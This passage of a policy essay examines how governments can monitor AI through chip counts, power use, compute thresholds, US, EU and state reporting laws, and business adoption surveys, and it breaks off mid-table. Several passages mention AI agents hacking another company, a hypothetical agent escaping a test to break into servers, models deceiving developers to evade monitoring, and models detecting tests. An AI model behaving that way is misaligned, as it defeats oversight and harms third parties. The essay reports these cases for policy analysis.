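The chip price is the weak point of the estimate. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, for $100 billion outside China, which works out to $25,000 a chip. But Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of the revenue to Hopper, which would mean 5 million chips at $25,000 or 4.2 million at $30,000.

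Huang's remarks provide a rare check on the method. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips, while Huang gave 4 million. It estimated 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15% below the 3 million implied by his remarks. Huang said 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each unit separately, so an official who copied his number would have double-counted the stock.

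The other manufacturers' output is harder to estimate. For Google's chips, Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and works out a price from estimated production costs. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates, so its figures carry over any errors those estimates share. Alongside its chip data, Epoch AI reports that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, with Nvidia supplying more than 60% of it. At that rate the total doubles roughly every seven months, so a chip census that takes a year to compile will be badly out of date when it is published.

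Sales figures also count chips that are still in boxes or have already failed. They are good for estimating how many chips exist worldwide, but nearly useless for working out where those chips are.

### Finding the data centres

Governments can estimate a site's computing power from its electricity use, which is harder to conceal than a purchase order. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building, which gives about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the 16,384 chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B would have needed about 23 megawatts, and a site with a 100-megawatt supply could power about 73,000 H100s.

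Planning files often show a data center's planned power supply before construction starts, because the developer needs permits for a substation or backup generators. Satellite images then show whether construction is on schedule. Analysts can also count the cooling units on the roof or beside the halls to estimate how much heat, and therefore how much power, the site can handle.

Permits and overhead images give only an upper limit on what a site has installed, because a permit describes what the owner hopes to install and a half-empty hall looks much like a full one from above. Analysts also have to guess the type of chip. If each chip uses twice as much electricity as an H100, the same power supply runs half as many chips, but the site might have more compute. A government with authority over the site can ask the owner for this information. In November, Malaysia's trade minister said that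 data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) is the most thorough public attempt to list the world's large AI computing clusters. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 clusters from 2019 to 2025 and found that the performance of the leading clusters doubled every nine months, while their power needs doubled every year. They estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance.

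Estimates of growth rates can still be accurate when coverage is low, if the missing clusters are like the ones on the list. Estimates of national shares are less reliable because coverage may differ between countries. About 75% of the performance on the list was in the United States and 15% in China, a ratio of five to one. If, for illustration, the list caught 20% of American capacity and 10% of Chinese capacity, the true ratio would be 2.5 to one. China has good reasons not to disclose clusters built with restricted chips, so the list probably understates its share, although nobody knows by how much.

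### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Smuggling barely affects the worldwide count of chips, because Nvidia has recorded the sale wherever the chip ends up, but it makes estimates of where the chips are less accurate. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reports that an Nvidia employee was detained in Taiwan in July 2026 on suspicion of falsifying documents, and that nine people were later indicted over servers smuggled to China. Prosecutions show that smuggling happens, but they are a poor guide to its extent, since their number depends as much on enforcement as on how much smuggling takes place.

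Renting is a bigger problem for monitoring, because a chip can be where the paperwork puts it while someone in another country uses it. In the early 2020s Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose quickly up the list of importers of advanced American chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy such chips but apparently could rent time on them in neighbouring countries. Even a satellite survey that located every chip would have counted any computing power they rented in Malaysia as Malaysian.

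Singapore-based Megaspeed provided Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia and is also suspected of diverting chips to China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. To find out who used a given chip last month, a government would need the cloud provider's customer records, and even those may list a shell company.

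### How better algorithms wear down a threshold

Suppose a government had perfect figures for every training run. A fixed threshold would still lose its meaning, because developers keep finding ways to get the same AI capability from less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years

compute needed = compute needed today / g^t

The table applies this to an AI capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. The last column gives the number of H100s that could do the training in 90 days at 40% utilisation, which is about 32,500 today.

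| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Compute needed after three years | H100s for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP | about 6,600 |
| 3x | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | about 1,200 |
| 4x | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | about 510 |
| 6x | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | about 150 |

At a rate of 3x, the developer would still need more chips than the American rented-compute limit of 758, unless it trained for nearly five months. At 6x, it would need a fifth of that number. The disagreement about the rate is far from settled.

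The lowest rate comes from Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI (2020), who found that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated a halving every eight months for language models, a gain of about 2.8x a year. Their 95% interval was five to 14 months, or 1.8x to 5.3x a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4x a year in a January 2025 essay. He sees unpublished results that academics don't, but he showed no calculation and was arguing about export controls.

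Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), raise the possibility that there is no single rate of algorithmic progress. Ho's estimate implies an efficiency gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested the period's main innovations in small models and added published findings on others, they could explain a gain of less than 100 times. They could account for nearly 7,000 times only after allowing for scale. This is because the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves a larger share of the compute in bigger models.

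If they are right, the headline rate overstates how much a small laboratory benefits from algorithmic progress, and the lower rows of the table are too alarming. But their historical data end in 2023, before reasoning models changed how developers train. I would not want a threshold to depend on 3x or 6x being correct.

Developers can also improve an existing model after its main training run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which many such techniques improved a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. A fivefold gain equals about 18 months of ordinary algorithmic progress at 3x a year.

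A fixed threshold also covers more models over time, as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds of models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, and warns that such counts tend to run low once a threshold falls behind the frontier, because nobody documents the more ordinary models. The regulator ends up with a long list of unremarkable models above the threshold, while cheaper models below it can have the capabilities that caused concern when it was set.

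### Is compute a useful warning of risk?

Pistillo and colleagues support using a compute threshold, provided that crossing it leads to closer scrutiny and doesn't count as a finding of danger. Compute goes up with performance, and a developer can estimate it before training and an outsider can verify it afterwards. Because very large runs are expensive, a high threshold also spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler reach much the same view in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They would use compute as a first filter, then base the precautions a developer has to take on tests and risk assessments.

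Llama 3.1 provides some support for the claim about performance. Before the main training run, Meta trained small models with at most 10^22 FLOP and used them, together with its older Llama 2 models, to predict how the 405-billion-parameter model would score on a set of science questions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the forecast was only slightly too low. But Meta was predicting its own model's score on one benchmark, using its own data and methods. A ministry comparing developers has none of those advantages, and a score on science questions does not directly measure risk.

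Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Small models regularly outperform much larger predecessors. She concludes that compute thresholds, as governments have designed them, are likely to fail.

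Three developments have since strengthened her case. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever worked, now takes up more of the effort. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, and learning from it takes another six. A hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters that learned from 10 trillion tokens of its own attempts would use 8 × 10^24 FLOP this way. Pistillo and colleagues note that "training compute" usually refers only to the final pre-training run, so a figure based on that definition would exclude all of this computation.

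Training compute does not include inference, the compute used to run a finished model. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, the attempts are independent, and the user can recognise a correct answer. Making 20 attempts raises the chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, with no change in training compute. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that developers rarely publish the data needed to account for inference.

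Distillation trains a model on the output of a stronger one, so its developer gets some of the benefit of the stronger model's compute without paying for it. Tom's Hardware reports that in July 2026 a White House official, Michael Kratsios, alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model this way, on rented Nvidia servers in Thailand. The allegation remains unproven. If it is true, K3's own training compute would understate the total compute behind the model, and a chip census would have counted the servers toward Thailand although a Chinese company was using them.

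Most of Hooker's argument is against treating a low compute figure as reassurance, and she is right about that. A model below the threshold may still be very capable if it learned from a stronger model, went through heavy reinforcement learning, or is run with a large inference budget. Her argument is weaker against the modest use of compute figures that Heim and Koessler propose. The companies that first reach a new level of AI capability still use huge numbers of chips, which they have to order and connect to a power supply many months ahead. Monitoring compute can therefore give governments notice of a model before it exists, which capability tests can't do.

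Inference also makes chip counts more informative than they used to be, while the amount of compute used to train each model becomes less informative. A developer can stay below a FLOP threshold by moving compute from training to inference, but it needs chips for both. A chip count would still miss a group that runs a downloaded open model on a few rented servers. To cover that case, a government has to test what the model can do.

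## Legal powers and agreements that give governments the data

Outsiders can only roughly estimate GPT-4's training compute, but OpenAI presumably has a record of it. Developers also know which safety tests a model failed and whether an agent broke out of a test environment. Governments can require companies to report this information or ask them to share it voluntarily, and the United States has tried both since 2023.

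### The American reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government question companies about industries important to national defence. Any company training, or intending to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the work. It also had to report who held the model's weights (its learned parameters), how it protected them from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

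Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The duty applied from a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second in one data centre. The order did not specify whether to count operations on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. The threshold is about 101,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers and half as many with 8-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of this size could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, so the two duties covered roughly the same few companies.

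In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making the reports routine. Each quarter, companies would have had to notify the department if they had done such work or planned to within six months. The department would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. Because the duty covered plans, officials would have heard about some models before training began. But they would have relied on the companies' own accounts of their tests. Under the Defense Production Act, the penalty for wilfully refusing to answer is a fine of at most $10,000 or up to a year in prison. Developers below the thresholds would not have had to report, even if they had copied a stronger model's abilities through distillation.

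President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and the Commerce Department never finalised the proposal. The duty rested on presidential authority, so he could end it without a vote in Congress. It had lasted less than fifteen months, too short to produce a data series that shows a trend.

### Access by agreement

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order on government access to frontier models before their release, and his administration finalised the framework in August. Participation is voluntary, and Britain's AISI also depends on developers' consent.

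Direct access to a model can teach officials more about AI capability than a reporting form, because testers can choose the tasks and improve the scaffold. Testers also benefit from the developer's advice on how to get the model to perform well. A company that resented the testing could withhold that advice and still comply with a legal demand.

The drawback is that the company decides what to share, and the tester may need its approval to publish, as METR did from OpenAI for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. A scheme tied to release dates can also miss what happens before release, when a developer may already be using the model for its own research.

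Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deployment. They would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and companies that refused would face daily fines. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the models covered, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. That would be a slow way to adjust the threshold, given that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power every year.

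### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gives the American government better data on chips abroad. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued it. The rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around limits on buying American chips, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

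The first source of data is licensing. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), equivalent to 758 H100s, to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and notes that the Biden administration's abandoned AI Diffusion Rule allowed low-volume orders more than twice as large without a licence.

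The rule also gives the government a way to get records showing who rents a chip. Suppliers must obtain, and be able to produce, details of a data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer. If the centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the problem before the sale, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

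Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a licence may be necessary when a data centre rents to a company outside the restricted countries, if that company is training models for a Chinese firm. Operators would therefore need to know who their customers' customers are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle them to that information.

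The third source is a monthly report. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, except when the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States. Suppliers using this exception must report each transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. Katten's summary of the rule assigns this duty to the American recipient, but its main text assigns it to the exporter, as do WilmerHale and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

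According to National Law Review, the report must state the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the export classification, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Suppose a supplier ships 10,000 H100s to an American cloud company's site in Malaysia on 10 March 2027. By 1 April, BIS should know that 158 million TPP went there and who received it. Because the report names the chip, nobody has to guess its generation.

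It does not show who rents those chips in May. The rule partly covers this by treating a change to a restricted use as a new transfer, which needs permission even if the chips have been in the building for years. But the operator has to report the change, or BIS has to find out some other way. Data centres that already rent out a "significant" amount to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. WilmerHale and A&O Shearman note that the rule doesn't define "significant".

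The rule also exempts computing power used only to recommend products or content, as shopping sites do, if the supplier reports the customer, the amount of TPP and the checks it made. Katten advises companies to confirm the exemption is available before relying on it because, according to the rule's preamble, such operators will need a licence after 90 days.

### What the chip rule misses

The rule doesn't cover chips in the United States. A supplier shipping to Germany for ordinary European customers files no monthly report. BIS adds together the capacity of data centres that operate as a single pool, so a customer can't avoid the threshold by splitting a job between linked sites. But a Chinese company that rented 11 million TPP from each of three unconnected providers would appear to stay under it, despite having about 2,085 H100s in total. The rule also provides no information about what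 anyone trained on the chips.

Licence records can be misread because they show what a company may ship, not what it has shipped. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes records released by the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, so an analyst who counted approvals as deliveries would have overstated China's computing power.

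Someone also has to follow up on suspicious records. Lau and colleagues, citing the New York Times, recount that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies on 23 November 2026.

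The rule may not fully survive a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was a service that export controls did not cover, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such services. Congress has not passed the bill, and WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule without that law. A court might strike down the controls on renting but leave the ordinary export licences in place. The government would then still learn where chips went but would lose much of its information about who was using them.

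Congress may give some of this a firmer legal basis. According to Lau and colleagues, lawmakers from both parties want to attach chip controls to the annual defence bill and have circulated language from several proposals. One would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. Nvidia says it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. This would provide useful evidence on chip location, the weakest part of any chip census, but the data would belong to Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in the results.

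### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10^25 FLOP in training, or of learning that it will. The Commission then presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", though the developer can argue that it does not.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a tenth of the one in Biden's 2023 order. A new model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B would use almost four times the EU threshold but would have been exempt under Biden's order. A company can reach the EU threshold in 90 days with only about 3,250 H100s at 40% utilisation, so the EU hears about more companies and has more ordinary models to sort through.

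Developers must also keep technical documentation, including training compute and test results, and give it to the Commission's AI Office when asked. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before then.

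The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can issue binding requests for information and has begun to do so. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the developer's interface or to the source code. A company that withholds information or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million.

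Because the Commission can run its own evaluations, it depends less on what companies choose to report. However, its results can still be misleading if evaluators fail to draw out a model's full capabilities or if the model detects that it is being tested. The Act applies to models that companies place on the European market, so a developer that used a model only for research in its own laboratory could argue that it had nothing to report.

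The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report incidents. A separate duty, which does not apply yet, will require suppliers of high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or helps run a power station, to report incidents to national authorities. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the duties on high-risk systems, and the first of these will now apply from December 2027. Until then, EU officials can learn about a dangerous failure in a frontier model but will have no comparable data on the hospitals and employers that use AI.

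Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harms. Meta refused to sign and has to show in other ways that it complies.

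### The American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which definitions limited to the main pre-training run leave out. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Few other governments ask for information about unreleased models.

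Every developer above the compute threshold must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state has no general power to test a model to check a report's accuracy, so it relies heavily on whistleblowers, whom the law protects from retaliation.

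New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. Federal rules could replace these state laws. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan's office said that the federal package she had drafted with Jay Obernolte would move the subject of these laws to the federal level.

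### Would a company have to report a break-in?

In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) links the incident to a burst of new bills in Congress. Suppose that in California in 2027, a developer's agents escape onto the internet during a test and break into another firm's servers, without hurting anybody.

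California might never receive a report of the break-in, because the company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it doesn't qualify as a critical incident under the state's law. Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

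In Europe, a developer that had signed the code would probably have five days to report a serious cyberattack. The chip rule would give the government no information, because no chips were transferred. Under the federal testing framework, the developer could choose whether to tell officials about the attack.

Under the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act, AI developers would have to report certain incidents within seven days. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* explains that the bill covers attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, theft of model weights, and the discovery that a model could help attack critical infrastructure or could, on its own, speed up the development of more powerful AI. The Commerce Department would choose which models to cover based on their capabilities, and would have 48 hours to tell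 congressional leaders about the most serious cases.

A duty to report only actual harm produces very few reports, and most arrive too late to serve as a warning. Near misses are more common, so they are more useful for spotting a trend, but deciding what counts as one takes more judgement. Two developers may disagree about whether an agent that ignored an instruction was evading oversight or malfunctioning, and if the definition is vague, the more cautious developer will send officials large numbers of trivial reports.

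### Compulsory or voluntary?

Supporters of mandatory reporting argue that a company has the strongest reason to stay silent about the incidents a government most needs to hear about. A voluntary system would collect reports mainly from cautious companies, which would then look more accident-prone than their rivals. A mandatory system holds every company to the same requirement. It also lets the government prescribe a form, so that answers can be compared from year to year.

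Two arguments for voluntary reporting are that agreements are quicker to change than statutes and that people reveal more when they don't fear punishment. In American aviation, for example, NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from pilots and others since 1976, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. But airlines and pilots must still report actual accidents, so aviation is a better argument for combining voluntary and mandatory reporting than for relying on voluntary reporting alone. Pilots also have much less money at stake than a company whose product launch depends on what it reports.

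Changes in either system can distort the figures. If 100 incidents happen in a year and companies report 20% of them, the government counts 20. If a new law then raises the reporting rate to 60% while the true number falls to 50, the count rises by 50% to 30 even though incidents have halved. Anyone using incident counts to follow a trend needs an independent estimate of how many go unreported, which could come from comparing company reports with those from outside evaluators.

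A draft bill from Anthropic would create such a second source. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and registered outside evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. An evaluator that does not depend on a developer for future work can contradict that developer's account. The bill would override some state laws on incident reporting, and the government could block a model only if it persuaded a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of very large-scale harm. Anthropic would be subject to these rules, which Congress should consider when it assesses the limits on the government's power.

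The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, also combines incident reports with outside review. Companies training frontier models would publish information about those models and submit to checks by independent organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan has been reworking the bill to expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

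A single federal reporting requirement would spare companies from filing several versions of the same report. One reason to keep the state laws as well is that they could still provide data if the federal requirement were repealed. When the previous federal requirement ended in January 2025, the federal government had no state data to fall back on. If a new one were repealed in 2027, California would still require reports unless Congress had already overridden its law.

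The American AI Security Act, also proposed in November 2026, is one of the competing proposals before Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan support for mandatory rules on frontier models but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain, with Democrats controlling Congress and a Republican in the White House.

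The case for legally requiring disclosure is strongest for incidents and training compute, because a company can leave these out without anyone noticing. For capability tests, officials need the developer's help as well as a legal right to the model, so a law that secured access but ended all cooperation might leave them with worse measurements. The Commission's powers come closest to providing both, since developers can cooperate through the code of practice but know that the AI Office can demand access if they don't.

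The table compares what the main channels reveal.

| Channel | AI capability | Compute | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 and proposal of 2024 (ended January 2025; never finalised) | Developers' own red-team results | Training runs above 10^26 operations; size and location of large clusters | No separate duty |
| US pre-release framework (August 2026, voluntary) | Access to models before release, if the developer agrees | No duty | No duty |
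| US chip rule (since 19 November 2026) | Nothing | Monthly reports on certain shipments to five countries; licence applications for large-scale renting to restricted companies | Nothing |
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Developers' test results; the Commission's own evaluations | Notice of models above 10^25 FLOP; training compute on request | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk |
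| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Published safety plans; summaries of risks from internal use | Little beyond the fact that a developer has passed 10^26 operations | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Published safety plans | Little | Incidents within 72 hours |

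## Official statistics for changes that build up slowly

The reporting laws and chip licences cover developers and data centres, so officials can't learn from them how many hospitals schedule operations with AI, how many of those hospitals rely on the same supplier, or whether graduates still find first jobs. Capability tests don't measure these things either, because a model's score is the same whether ten firms use it or a million. Tracking these changes requires asking comparable firms and people the same questions for years.

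Adoption, the share of firms that use AI, is the easiest series to collect, but it can hide the changes that matter most. A firm that uses AI to tidy its emails and one that could not process an order without it both count as adopters. If every adopter moved to the same supplier, the adoption rate would not change, but one outage could stop all of them. Dependence and market concentration therefore need their own series, alongside jobs, electricity and incidents. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) suggest in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments ask the companies that host models for usage by industry and for the number of minutes a model is down each month.

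### A survey question that changed

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI since September 2023 in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, whose results it publishes every two weeks. The sample is about 1.2 million businesses in six panels, and each business gets the questions every 12 weeks for a year, according to Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

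At first the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. In November 2025 it changed the phrase to "in any business function". A bakery that used AI only for its accounts should have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* gives the first figure, 3.7%. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, reports the last figure under the old wording and the first under the new. The 2026 figures come from Bonney and colleagues.

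| Date | Question | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | 10% |
| November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| April 2026 | Any business function | about 18% |
| Autumn 2026 (firms' own expectation) | Any business function | about 22% |

Joining the results from the old and new survey questions into one line makes AI adoption appear to rise from 3.7% to about 18% by the end of 2025, or 6.4 points a year. On the old question alone, it rose by about 3.2 points a year, so the change of wording doubles the apparent growth rate. The joined line also shows a sharp jump in autumn 2025, which is mostly an artefact of the new wording, followed by a stall. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports usage between 17% and 20% from December to May, but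 six months is too short to tell a stall from slow growth.

A statistical office can repair such a break by asking the old and new questions in the same weeks, each to a random half of the sample. Analysts then divide the new question's result by the old one's to get a *linking factor*, and multiply the earlier figures by it. Using the September and November figures in place of a proper overlap gives a factor of 17.3 / 10 = 1.73, which raises the 2023 figure to 6.4%. With this adjustment, adoption rises a little less than threefold by the end of 2025, rather than nearly fivefold.

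The stand-in is imperfect because firms kept adopting AI between September and November. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, a chart on his personal site, Poleg estimates growth on the old question at 4.4 percentage points a year from August 2024. At that rate, the old question would have given about 10.7% in November, and the factor would be closer to 1.6.

Even a real overlap has to last a while. The survey gets about 20,000 responses a round, according to the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). If the Bureau split one round in half, sampling error alone could put the factor between about 1.6 and 1.9.

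One national factor also won't fit every industry. Allen reports that the new wording raised the figure for professional services by 47%, to about 33%, and the figure for manufacturing by 159%, which works out at about 12%. Applying the national factor would have given 39% for professional services and 8% for manufacturing. A chart linked this way would therefore show a false fall in AI use in professional services in November 2025 and a false rise in manufacturing.

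An overlap also cannot show how the two questions were related two years earlier. Multiplying the 2023 figure by the ratio between the two results would give 6.4%, while adding the 7.3-point difference would give 11%. The original series should therefore still be published alongside any linked one. The default should be to plot the two wordings as separate lines, as Poleg does in *Firms using AI*.

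### Firms, workers and the people who answer

In late 2025 about 18% of firms used AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and about 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Allen compares the three surveys that produced these figures and attributes most of the difference to what each one counts. Large firms use AI more, and firms with at least 250 employees make up under 1% of American firms but employ 56% of workers.

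That explanation accounts for only part of the 60-point gap between the two business surveys. The working-paper version of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights the Census answers by employment and gets 32%, which closes only 14 points of the gap. Most of the rest presumably comes from causes Allen treats as secondary, such as the wording of each survey's question and the pressure executives may feel to look up to date.

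To judge dependence, it is better to follow the employment-weighted figure, along with how deeply firms use AI. So far, use is shallow. Of firms that use AI, 57% do so in three or fewer business functions, and only 2% of firms report cutting jobs because of it.

Around 90% of the businesses did not respond in the months when the Bureau asked these more detailed questions. Bias in who answers would distort the trend only if it changed over time. For example, if 18% of firms use AI and 10% of users and non-users alike respond, the survey will correctly show 18%. If AI users then become keener to talk about it and their response rate rises to 12%, the survey will show 21%, even though the share of firms using AI has not changed.

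### How long a trend takes to show

Suppose the true adoption rate in some industry rises by 0.5 points a quarter, and each quarterly figure misses the truth by a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. An analyst fits a straight line through n quarters. If σ is the noise, the standard error of the slope is

σ / √(n(n² − 1) / 12)

With six quarters of data, the standard error of the slope is 1 / √17.5, or 0.24 points per quarter. A slope of 0.5 is then 2.1 standard errors from zero, just above the two that analysts commonly require before they call a trend real. With five quarters, it is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. If the noise doubles to 2 points, the analyst needs ten quarters, because the slope is 1.9 standard errors from zero with nine and 2.3 with ten.

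The calculation assumes a straight trend, an unchanged question, no seasonal pattern, and independent errors of a known, constant size. Real surveys break several of these assumptions. For example, the Census panels keep the same businesses for a year, so an unusual panel can distort several quarters in a row. If the analyst has to estimate the noise from the same few points, the usual test becomes stricter and requires a seventh quarter. With six quarters, the estimated slope will also fall short of two standard errors by chance in nearly half of all cases. Eight quarters would raise the chance of detection to about 90%.

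When 18% of firms use AI, a simple random sample of 1,500 firms gives a noise of roughly 1 percentage point, and a sample of fewer than 400 gives 2 points. The national figure is much more precise because it uses 20,000 responses. The wait of six to ten quarters therefore applies to single industries and smaller states, where a dangerous dependence might appear first.

Slower trends also take longer to detect. Poleg estimates that adoption on the old question grew by 1.2 points a year before August 2024 and by 4.4 points a year afterwards. With 1 point of noise, the faster trend would be detectable after four quarters and the slower one after nine. If there is a break in the series and no linking factor, the count of quarters starts again. For an industry that matches the first example, the sixth quarterly figure on the new question won't be available until early 2027.

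### Why two studies of young workers disagree

Two studies from late summer 2026 seem to disagree about whether AI is hurting people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found a growing shortfall in employment, while *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no unusual unemployment. The rates in the right-hand column come from Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026).

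| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Fairlie and Wu |
|---|---|---|
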